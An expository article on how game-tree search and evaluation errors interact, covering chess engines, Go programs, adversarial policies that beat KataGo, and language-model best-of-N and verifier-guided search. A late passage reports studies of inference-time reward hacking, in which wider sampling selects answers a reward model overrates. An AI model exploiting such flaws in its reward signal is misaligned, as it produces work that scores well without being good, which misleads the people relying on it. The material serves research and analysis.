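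The predicted length of the game affects Lc0's choices through a bonus, which is added to the score of a line that the network expects to shorten a won game or lengthen a lost one. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* states that the bonus can't exceed 0.03 and applies only if the internal score $Q$, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, is above 0.80 or below −0.80. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, the default threshold was 0 before version 0.30.0, so the bonus could affect positions that were far from decided. Leela Chess Zero also lists the threshold of 0.8 among its tournament settings, with a bonus of 0.0027 per move saved, which would reach the cap at about eleven moves.

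Unlike mate-distance scoring, this bonus can outweigh a difference in the estimated result. A line scored 0.98 can overtake one scored 0.99 if the network predicts that it will be sufficiently shorter. If those estimates are exact and the alternative to winning is a draw, the program gives up one win in a hundred to finish sooner. The developers presumably accept this because the estimates aren't exact, and because a program that moves its pieces back and forth without making progress may lose more wins than that. Lc0 has a stricter option for endgames with few enough pieces to look up in a precomputed table. It allows only the winning moves with the shortest distance to a capture or pawn move that restarts the fifty-move count. This option never trades away a win, but it is off by default, and the developers warn that the resulting play is faster but not necessarily optimal.

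### Points that do not count in Go

In Go, the player with more points wins, and a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by forty. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first superhuman Go program, needlessly gave away points in the endgame. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019) traced these moves to AlphaGo's training, which scored games only as wins or losses. When the estimated chance of winning is close to 0 or 1, it is almost the same after a good move as after a wasteful one.

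Their program, SAI, estimates how the chance of winning would change if the player received $x$ bonus points:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(a + x)}}$$

Here $a$ is the player's expected lead and $\beta$ measures how certain that lead is. Take $\beta = 1$ and a lead of 10 points. With no bonus, the chance of winning is 0.99995. A careless move that gives away two points lowers it to 0.99966, a difference that noise could easily hide from the program. If we set $x = -10$, as if the player had to give back its whole lead, the good move scores 0.50 and the careless one scores 0.12.

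SAI can shift the calculation towards an even game by different amounts. At the extreme, it plays every position as if the game were balanced, which Morandin and colleagues describe as a greedy agent that tries to grab every point. Such an agent also takes risks that make no sense for a player who only wants to win. Suppose one move keeps the 10-point lead, while another leads to a 20-point lead in 60% of the lines searched and a 5-point deficit in the rest. The safe move almost always wins, and the risky one wins about 60% of the time. After subtracting the 10-point lead, the agent scores the safe move 0.50 and the risky one 0.60, so it chooses the risky one. On a small 9×9 board, SAI made fewer slack moves than Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's design, and it also beat a professional player.

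KataGo, another Go program, leaves the chance of winning unchanged in its objective and adds a separate term for the score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, weighted this term at 0.5 at first and later at 0.4. He also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point, because a single win or loss per game gives it little information about which part of the board it misjudged. Those predictions help the network learn even if the search never uses them to choose a move. The score term directly affects the choice, so KataGo can prefer a move with a slightly lower chance of winning if the move should bring enough extra points.

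## Searching further where a position is unstable

Most repairs for the horizon effect change where the search stops, rather than changing the program's objective as a bonus for finishing sooner does. They search extra plies from positions whose score is likely to change within a move or two. Each repair needs a trigger, a fast test that picks out such positions, and it fails wherever that test is wrong.

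### Settling the captures

Quiescence search uses captures as its trigger. Marsland finds the idea in the earliest papers on computer chess. Shannon wanted to evaluate only "relatively quiescent" positions, and Alan Turing called them "dead". At each leaf, the program does the following:

1. It evaluates the position as it stands.
2. It tries each capture that the player to move could make, and repeats the whole procedure on the position that results.
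3. It keeps whichever score is best for the player to move, including the score from step 1.
4. It stops when there are no captures left to try.

If $s_c$ is the position after capture $c$, the score is

$$Q(s) = \begin{cases} \max\left(E(s),\ \max_{c} Q(s_c)\right) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min\left(E(s),\ \min_{c} Q(s_c)\right) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

and the main search uses $Q$ in place of $E$ at its leaves.

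Lai gives the example of a queen that takes a pawn on the last ply of a line. Suppose material was level before the capture, another black pawn guards the square, and a white knight also attacks it. White is now a pawn up, so the score is +1. If Black takes the queen, the score falls to 1 − 9 = −8. White could stop there, but retaking with the knight improves the score to −7, and no captures remain. Black prefers −7 to the +1 from leaving the queen alone, so Black takes the queen. The leaf therefore scores −7, and the main search rejects the line.

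Step 1 matters because players don't have to capture. If Black's only capture would have given up a queen for a well-guarded pawn, Black would have kept the score as it stood. Programmers call this option standing pat, and it represents all of a player's quiet moves.

The procedure always ends, because every capture removes a piece and a chessboard holds at most 30 pieces that a player can capture, and it usually ends quickly. According to Lai, all engine authors include captures of a more valuable piece, but they disagree about other captures, promotions, checks, and pawn moves that threaten to promote. Including too many moves leaves less time for the main search, while including too few brings back a milder form of the horizon effect. Marsland reports that some commercial programs managed well without quiescence search and instead calculated the result of each exchange directly.

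### Quiet moves that a capture search misses

Standing pat assumes that the player to move has some quiet move that keeps the score. Suppose a black knight lands on a square where it attacks White's queen and rook, and the main search ends there. White has no captures, so the search counts the material as level. But White can save the queen and not the rook, so it will lose two points if it can recapture the knight, or five if it can't. Marsland lists forks like this one and threats of checkmate as the main weaknesses of quiescence search. The assumption also fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse.

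A search that only considers captures can also find losses that aren't real. In one of Berliner's positions, Black attacks both white rooks, but taking one with the queen allows White to give checkmate on the back row. The checkmate isn't a capture, so the search misses it and scores the rook as lost. In another position, neither side can capture anything. White has one pawn that Black can't stop from becoming a queen, and Black has three pawns that are still far from promotion. Berliner was sure that every program of the time, playing Black, would refuse a draw, because three such pawns score higher than one.

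These failures support Berliner's objection to having two searches, since a program can delay a threat until only the second search can find it, as with the trapped bishop. Adding more kinds of moves to the second search makes it more like the first, but each addition takes more time at every leaf. Material is also only one term in the evaluation. A capture search doesn't check whether a knight can stay on a good square or whether a blocked bishop will ever get out. Berliner concluded that a program should settle every term before using the score.

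Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, developed a more general trigger that doesn't depend on captures. His method lets a player pass. Some legal move is nearly always better than passing, so the score after a pass is a lower limit on what the player can achieve, and the opponent's passes give upper limits. The search stops early in lines where these limits make further search unnecessary and continues in others. Beal argued that the limits are more reliable than the evaluations they come from, and the method works for any game that minimax can handle. Zugzwang is again the exception, since a player in zugzwang would rather pass than move.

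### Extra plies for selected lines

Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program and the Northwestern University chess program used a different safeguard. When they found a new best line, they searched two plies beyond its end to check that the advantage was still there. In the trapped-bishop position, this is enough to expose the first pawn sacrifice.

Two plies expose a threat that needs one more move, but not one that needs two. Berliner called the method a stop-gap and printed a position for doubters to try on their own programs. He thought programmers rarely noticed the problem because their programs played at a level where two-move threats seldom decided the game.

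Checks are a natural reason to search further because a program can use them to delay almost anything. Many programs add one ply to the search depth for each check in a line. A delaying check and its reply use two plies, but the extension adds one, so a program needs twice as many checks to push a loss beyond the search depth. The extension doesn't counter delays that offer pawns or chase pieces.

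Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) proposed singular extensions, which can be triggered without any knowledge of chess. A move is singular if it scores better than every alternative by a set margin, and the program searches such a move one ply deeper. If White has just taken Black's queen, retaking may score nine points higher than any other reply, which makes it singular. Replies to delaying moves are often singular for the same reason, so the extension restores some of the plies used up by delaying checks, captures and sacrifices. It helps less when the opponent has two good replies to a delay, since neither stands out.

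The idea of singular extensions came from a game that the program Bebe lost, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*. Both programs followed a long forced line without determining which would come out ahead, until both searches suddenly showed that Bebe's position was lost. Bebe's co-author Tony Scherzer remarked to Hsu and others that selective extensions had replaced the old idea of selective pruning.

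With any extension, a line may keep triggering it and the search may never finish. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, some programs therefore set a maximum or extend by only half a ply in less important lines.

### One set of rules for the whole search

Berliner wanted to remove the boundary between the two searches. If the same rules choose the moves at every ply, delaying a threat can't push it into a part of the search that doesn't check for it. Alternatively, he suggested that the program could keep a description of each threat it finds and look for that threat again during the quiescence search. It could then use what it found in one line to evaluate another.

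Berliner showed that a search without a fixed depth will still end if each position leads, on average, to fewer than one further position. His program, CAPS-II, got closer to this limit by using chess knowledge to choose a few relevant moves at each position, between 1.5 and 3 on average. He regularly let it search ten plies deep, while the best programs of the time searched five.

CAPS-II did well on puzzles for human players and solved some that required long sequences of moves. It failed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it played whole games poorly. Berliner blamed missing chess knowledge that he could add later. Having one set of rules also has a more general drawback. If the rules leave out a type of move, the program misses it at the first ply as well as the tenth, whereas a full search at least examines every move down to its search depth.

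He also accepted that any real program needs some limit on depth or time. He expected the remaining errors to be far smaller than those of the horizon effect, but CAPS-II was too incomplete to test this in ordinary games.

### How much extensions add to playing strength

Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu tested singular extensions in ChipTest, which won the 1987 North American computer chess championship. Many people attributed the win to ChipTest's speed, but the three researchers thought the extensions were the main reason. They also reported that the extensions added little work to the search.

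Anantharaman himself was apparently less positive by 1990. In the newsgroup thread *Singular extensions*, Komputer Korner (1998) passed on a report that Anantharaman had found that year that the extensions only broke even, because looking for singular moves used up the gain. Hyatt replied that this was true of test sets made up of tactical puzzles, but that in actual games he had seen ChipTest's successors overwhelm their opponents. In one game against Cray Blitz, he said, the search found the win of a piece ten full moves before Cray Blitz did. Hyatt's point about puzzles is a good one, since those positions are chosen because they contain a tactic. But a few memorable games don't show how much the extensions add on average.

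Measuring a program's strength reliably took more games than researchers could easily play. Anantharaman (1991) wrote that estimating strength to within 20 rating points with 95% confidence took a vast amount of computation. A direct match between two equally strong versions would need more than 1,000 games to reach that precision if none were drawn.

Volunteers who test the open-source engine Stockfish now play far more games than that. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, updated estimates of how much each part of Stockfish's search contributes. Each test used 20,000 games, at ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, with an error of about 3 points on the Elo rating scale.

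| Part of Stockfish's search | What it does | Estimated gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning at shallow depth | Skips unpromising moves near the leaves | about 200 |
| Singular extensions | Searches a move deeper if it is much better than the others | about 60 |
| Futility pruning | Stops when the score is too far from mattering | about 50 |
| Razoring | Cuts hopeless-looking lines short near the leaves | about 2 |

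The figures for singular extensions and razoring come from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018), and the other two come from VandeVondele. A gain of 60 points means scoring about 58.5% against an otherwise identical program. VandeVondele also found that the gain from singular extensions didn't depend on how much time the program had.

Stockfish seems to gain more from reducing its search of weak moves than from extending its search of critical ones. The two work together, though, because pruning frees the time that extensions use. These tests measured only wins, draws and losses, so they don't show how much of the 60 points came from avoiding the horizon effect.

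The gain also varies between programs. In *ELO value of TTSE?*, Tom asked other chess programmers what they had gained from a version that tests only the best move remembered from an earlier search. Fabio Gobbato reported 10 to 20 points after many attempts. John Stanback had never gained anything and left it out of his program, Wasp, although he suspected he had implemented it wrongly.

### A correct move for the wrong reason

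Manufacturers of chess computers in the 1980s didn't always explain how they had dealt with the horizon effect. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) recalls making up test positions to find out. In one, White has a pawn on its way to becoming a queen, and Black can win easily by ignoring it and advancing the king. Several programs instead gave all six of Black's pawns to White's bishop, one after another, and lost the game.

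A harder test was a 1922 puzzle by Leonid Kubbel, in which White seems unable to stop a black pawn from promoting. The solution begins with a knight sacrifice and ends in checkmate eleven plies later, just after Black gets a new queen. One of the best table-top computers of 1983 found the sacrifice after about an hour and a half. Friedel was impressed because computers of the time couldn't search that deep.

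One of his readers, Timm Deeg, then moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer hadn't found the checkmate. It had given up the knight to push Black's promotion past its search depth, and this happened to be the winning move. The original position alone couldn't reveal this, because a deep enough search would have chosen the same move. When Friedel let the computer think all night, it switched back to a losing king move. Friedel says that any program today finds the sacrifice within a second or two and then announces a forced checkmate.

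### Exact values for small endgames

Extensions postpone when a program has to estimate. An endgame tablebase removes the need to estimate by storing the result of every position with few pieces. Programmers build one backwards, starting with all the checkmates and then finding the positions from which a player can force them. When the search reaches a stored position, it uses the exact value $V^*$ instead of the evaluation $E$. Because $V^*$ accounts for every continuation, the search can't miss a loss that comes after that position.

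Complete tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and the largest take up terabytes. They add little to Stockfish's rating, presumably because most games are decided before so few pieces remain. Beal, whose thesis includes work on endings with a king and pawn against a king, knew of no way to extend complete tables to the rest of chess.

When a search combines exact values with estimates, it may prove that a position is at least a draw without determining whether it is a win. A single score can't represent both that fact and an estimate, but Beal found that a program could pass all of this information up the tree by backing up three values for each position.

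### Berliner's forecast

Berliner doubted that deeper search could cure the horizon effect. In 1974 he also predicted that programs whose computation grows exponentially with search depth would never play at master level. In 1983, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon's program Belle earned a US Master rating, mainly by using special hardware to search deeper. Deep Thought reached a rating of 2500 in 1989, a level at which a human player may hope to become a grandmaster.

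His estimate of the work required was fairly good. He estimated that searching two plies deeper took about 20 times the work, and he thought a master had to look at least 14 plies ahead once a game. Going from 5 plies to 14 in every line would multiply the work by $20^{4.5}$, or about 700,000. He also calculated that a program doing ten times as much work per position could examine 5,000 positions a move, which implies about 50,000 for existing programs. By Lai's figures, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At three minutes a move, that is 36 billion positions, about 720,000 times the 50,000 for the earlier programs.

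The close match is partly luck, because these figures are rough and Deep Blue didn't search every line to the same depth. But it shows that Berliner failed to foresee computers becoming fast enough to handle the exponential growth of the search. He also overestimated the depth that master play requires, since Belle reached that level on much slower hardware.

He had reasonable grounds for the prediction, because progress had stalled and tournaments seemed to favour programs that searched fewer moves and evaluated them more carefully. But by 1980, Belle had easily beaten Chaos, one of the last strong selective programs, in a playoff for the world computer championship. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence yet that depth could make up for missing knowledge. Even in 1984, panelists disagreed about when a computer would be the unrivalled expert at chess, with answers ranging from five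 years to Marsland's own "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

Berliner's claim about the horizon effect held up longer than his forecast. In 1991, after Deep Thought's success, Marsland wrote that all programs still showed the effect and that it was an unresolved defect. A program with this defect can still be very strong, because the errors only matter in games where they come up and the opponent can exploit them. Deeper search makes such games rarer, even if some errors remain possible at every depth. The programs that disproved the forecast also adopted part of Berliner's approach, since ChipTest and its successors searched critical lines further than others.

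### What remains in present engines

Engines now search most moves less deeply than the nominal depth. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, many conditions that used to trigger extensions now mark moves whose search shouldn't be cut short. The anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* describes the nominal depth as little more than a counter, with some lines typically reaching twice as far. Stockfish's quiescence search is still narrow. It considers captures and promotions, but it considers checks only on its first ply.

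A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold forever despite being far behind in material. Suppose White is a rook up but can't break through. If the evaluation mainly counts material, the leaves score about +5 at both 10 and 40 plies. The score doesn't change suddenly, so it doesn't trigger an extension, and a quiescence search finds nothing to settle. A tablebase helps only if few enough pieces are left. Otherwise the search has to reach a draw by the fifty-move rule, which can be 100 plies away or more.

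Misjudging a fortress can lose either side half a point or more. The stronger side may trade pieces to reach a drawn fortress that it evaluates as winning, when another plan would have won. The weaker side may reject the fortress because it scores −5 and choose a line that scores −3 but loses.

Friedel describes a 1951 puzzle by J. Hasek that seems to be of this kind, in which White has to find a way to draw. A reader, Manuel Rodriguez, ran the engine Rybka 3 on it for 36 hours without finding the draw, but he used an ordinary computer more than a decade before Friedel's article. In 2020, Friedel still considered the puzzle a challenge for engines on computers about 100 times faster, and he invited readers to try theirs. He suggested that human players learn the draw by defending it against a computer, which will exploit any inaccurate move but may never evaluate the position as a draw.

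## How search selects positions the evaluation overrates

An engine misjudges a fortress because its evaluation scores the leaves wrongly. The horizon effect depends on where the search stops, but errors like this can occur wherever it stops. Every evaluation scores some positions too high and others too low. A search looks for the highest score, which a leaf can get because the position is good or because the evaluation overrates it. The more leaves the search compares, the more overrated ones it can choose from.

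### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

The proof is short. Suppose leaf $i$ has the true value $\mu_i$ and the unbiased score $X_i$. Let $c$ be the leaf with the highest score and $b$ the leaf that is really best. Then $X_c \ge X_b$ and $\mu_c \le \mu_b$, so

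$$X_c - \mu_c \ \ge\ X_b - \mu_b .$$

The right side is the error in the score of one fixed leaf, which averages zero. The left side is the error in the score of the chosen leaf, so its average is at least zero. It is above zero if errors ever make a worse leaf score higher than the best one.

The size of the effect depends on the number of leaves. Suppose every leaf is really worth 0, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner can also take a guaranteed 0.5 instead of a leaf.

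| Leaves | Average highest score | Chance that it exceeds 0.5 | What the planner gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 52% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97.5% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 100% | 0 |

With 100 leaves, the planner rejects the certain 0.5 for a leaf scored at about 2.5 but worth 0. With only two leaves, it would take the 0.5 almost half the time. Beyond 100 leaves, the highest score grows slowly, reaching only about 4.9 with a million.

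Leaves of equal value are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures in their paper, but the corrected figures still show less disappointment when the true values are further apart, because errors then change the choice less often.

Suppose instead that the true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m_n$ is the average highest score for $n$ leaves in the table, the chosen leaf has on average

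$$\text{score} = m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{true value} = \frac{m_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the highest-scoring of 10 leaves has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 1,000 leaves, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The wider search overrates its choice by more, but it still finds a better leaf on average. So the optimizer's curse doesn't by itself explain why a planner would do worse with more leaves to choose from. The overrating can lead to bad choices when the planner compares the winning score with a more accurate value, such as the certain 0.5, or when some scores are noisier than others.

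### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The planner starts with a prior, its belief about the leaves before it sees their scores. If the prior has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$, a score $x$ becomes

$$\hat{x} = \mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu_0).$$

In the first example, the leaves don't differ in value, so $\tau = 0$. Every score shrinks to 0 and the planner takes the certain 0.5. In the second example, the adjustment halves each score, so the highest of the 1,000 scores drops from 4.58 to 2.29, which matches that leaf's true value on average.

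Halving every score doesn't change the order of the leaves, so the planner still picks the same one. The order can change if some scores are less reliable than others. With $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, a quiet position that scores 1.0 with an error of 0.5 has an adjusted score of 0.8, while a tactical position that scores 1.5 with an error of 2 has an adjusted score of 0.3. The planner now picks the quiet position.

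Doing this requires knowing how noisy the planner's scores are and how much the true values vary. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate that variation from the scores themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one on decision trees, published a year later, use this method.

Shrinking doesn't help with an error that many leaves share. If an evaluation overrates every position with a certain pattern by three points, the scores for those positions are consistent with each other and don't reveal the mistake. The planner would need outside evidence that its evaluation overrates the pattern.

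### What the opponent's choices do to the bias

So far, the planner has had no opponent and has picked the highest score. In a game, minimax also picks the lowest score whenever the opponent moves, which favours positions that the evaluation underrates.

Suppose White has ten moves and Black has ten replies to each, and all 100 resulting positions are really worth 0. With the same errors as before, the lowest of ten scores averages −1.54. White then picks the highest of ten such minima, which averages about −0.70, whereas a planner choosing freely among the 100 leaves would expect 2.51. If the search adds a third ply, with ten more moves for White, the average becomes about +1.12. The sign depends on which player makes the last choice before the leaves. (The errors themselves can also grow as the search passes them up through many plies.)

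A pessimistic average doesn't protect White from overrating a particular move. Suppose White can make 30 sacrifices, each of which loses to exactly one reply, and the evaluation independently fails to recognise each losing position 5% of the time. When it fails, minimizing over Black's replies doesn't reveal the refutation, so the sacrifice looks sound. The chance that this happens for at least one sacrifice is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%, and White will play such a sacrifice if no other move scores as well.

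Minimax also assumes that Black will use White's evaluation to choose replies. If Black knows where that evaluation is wrong, Black can instead aim for positions that White overrates.

### Go programs that an adversary can steer

KataGo, the Go program with the added score term, uses Monte Carlo tree search. The search adds one position to the tree at a time, and programmers measure its length in visits. A neural network scores each new position. The program averages the scores below each move and spends most of its visits on promising moves. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but not an error shared by all the positions.

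In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit such errors. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they couldn't see its weights. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this attack with a rule against premature passing and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of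 the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary otherwise plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

KataGo's developer then started some training games from hand-written ring positions, and KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated between training a new adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional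 network, which works outward from local patterns. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Go program | Attack | Adversary's wins, by the program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 100% with no search; 97.3% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo after training on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
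| Same defence, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 |
| Same defence, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Final adversary's ring | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | New adversary's ring | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. The win rates at 1 million and 10 million visits are based on only 50 games each, and the one at 100,000 visits on 40, so they could easily be off by ten points.

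More search helped KataGo against every attack in the table that the researchers tested at more than one visit count, but by very different amounts. After nine rounds of defence, eight times as many visits cut the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. Against the undefended KataGo, increasing the visits about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million, only cut the win rate from 97.3% to 72%. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and ten million take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

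The difference probably depends on how soon the search reaches a position that the network scores correctly. Until then, the network overrates positions throughout the tree in the same way, so averaging more of them doesn't help. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments, describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which search can fix more easily than the ring.

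The defences increased the computation an attack required, but each new adversary still needed much less than the program it beat. The final adversary in the nine-round experiment used 26% of its opponent's training computation, and the new one used less than 5%. The vision transformer also lost, which suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

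A network that mixes both designs may reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such a network and a purely convolutional one on a million human games. They then estimated the adversary's chance of a successful attack on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and got 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. But the adversary in those games was trained against KataGo, not the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested looked much better before they trained a new adversary against it.

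In these experiments, the adversary selected positions that KataGo overrated, first in training and then in each game. KataGo's search failed to correct the scores in time, but the experiments don't show that it made the errors worse.

### Choosing among finished answers

Language models offer a clearer test of selection because the search doesn't need a cutoff. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N complete answers to a question, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. This is a one-ply search in which every leaf is a complete answer, so a bad choice can't come from stopping too early.

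Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They used an open reward model to choose one answer, then checked whether it was correct. To penalise unusual answers, they also trained another network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward score.

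| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. The first figure is probably slightly too high because it is the highest of several measured accuracies. This is a small instance of the optimizer's curse, and it can't explain a drop from 17.3% to 1.7%.

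Independent, equally noisy errors don't explain it either, because in that model the chosen leaf keeps improving as the search widens. Yu, Wu and Block argue that the reward model is reliable only for typical answers. A larger N brings in more unusual answers, some of which score highly for superficial features. Like Bayesian shrinkage, the penalty lowers a score more when the score is less trustworthy.

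The last column is the strongest evidence against the reward model. Using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score, gave better results than the reward model on all three tests. Combining the penalty with the reward score beat the penalty alone only on GSM8K, the test whose training questions the researchers had used to train the penalty.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out what shapes such a curve can take. Rank all the answers a model might give by reward score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest, and let $r(u)$ be the true quality of an answer at rank $u$. The average true quality of the best of $n$ answers is

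$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du .$$

As $n$ grows, $n u^{n-1}$ puts more weight on the highest ranks. Khalaf and colleagues proved that $f$ is either monotonic or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is one best $n$, and generating more answers than that lowers the true quality.

An evaluator can be right about nearly all answers and still produce this curve. Suppose the reward model ranks the lower 95% of answers correctly but overrates the top 5%. A single random answer falls in the top 5% one time in 20, but the best of 10 does so 40% of the time, and the best of 50 about 92% of the time. The reward model would do very well on a test of randomly chosen answers, yet a wide search would almost always select an answer it overrates.

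Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case with 60,000 answers to one prompt, making the true reward fall as the score rose among the highest-scoring answers. When only the top 5% of answers had this fault, choosing at random with a preference for high scores gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer. The advantage began at around 50 answers.

They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, using 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In some runs, the larger model's score for the chosen answer rose and then fell as the program chose among more answers. The larger model is imperfect too, so its scores only approximate true quality. Their method for finding the best $n$ needs some answers with trusted scores, which a designer may not have.

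### Choosing among unfinished answers

A program can also search while the language model is still generating a solution. After each step, a learned verifier scores several possible continuations, and the program keeps the ones with the highest scores. The verifier therefore has to score partial solutions, as a chess evaluation function scores positions before the game is over.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this kind of search with generating solutions independently. They used two seven-billion-parameter language models and two kinds of verifier. One verifier estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They measured how often at least one completed solution was right.

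The search was ahead when each method produced one complete solution, but it fell behind as the number of solutions rose to 32. On the hardest competition problems, search with the step verifier went from 2.5 percentage points ahead to 37.8 behind. With the other verifier, it went from 7.0 ahead to 23.9 behind, and the deficit grew to 32.8 when the training data left out problems of that difficulty.

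To find out why the search failed, the researchers checked whether partial solutions to the unsolved problems could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had at some step found one or more that could, but discarded them all. Independent solutions avoid this because no verifier can discard them before they are complete.

The comparison gives independent solutions an advantage by counting a problem as solved if any of the 32 is right, although a person who needs one answer still has to pick it out. But the search used more computation per completed solution, because it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

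*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested one seven-billion-parameter language model, with a step verifier from the same developer, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Each method had to choose an answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight complete solutions, chosen by the verifier | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping four partial solutions | 71.8–71.9% |
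| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| Eight solutions with a perfect choice among them | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search generated much more text than best-of-eight, but their accuracy was not clearly better or worse. A search that took the highest-scoring step each time did no better with 20 candidates per step than with 6 (71.2% and 71.6%). The verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only at about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search can go wrong both because it uses these less reliable early scores and because it uses them many times. Monte Carlo tree search, which relied only on the scores of finished solutions, ranked best on average among the tree searches.

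### When more candidates help

In each of these studies, more candidates helped up to a point. Verifier-guided search beat independent sampling when each produced a single solution, and best-of-N improved before it declined. A mediocre evaluator can reject obviously bad answers, but as N grows, the search has to distinguish between answers that all score highly, where the evaluator may be much less reliable.

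With an exact evaluator, adding candidates never hurts, because the highest true value in a set can't fall when the set gets larger. In the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, an exact checker would have achieved 79.8% with the same eight solutions, so the learned verifier lost about seven points by choosing wrongly. Yu, Li and Wang found the same gap when they generated up to 256 candidates for the first step of a solution. As they added candidates, an ideal selector solved that step for more and more problems, while the learned verifiers improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

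Positions can be checked exactly in Nim, which has a known rule for identifying wins, and in chess endgames covered by a tablebase, but most reasoning tasks have no such rule or table. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of tree search with language models, describes a persistent gap between learned step verifiers and perfect ones. Better training data can narrow this gap, but step-by-step labels are expensive, and automatic labeling has so far worked only in narrow fields such as mathematics.

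## When deeper search makes decisions worse

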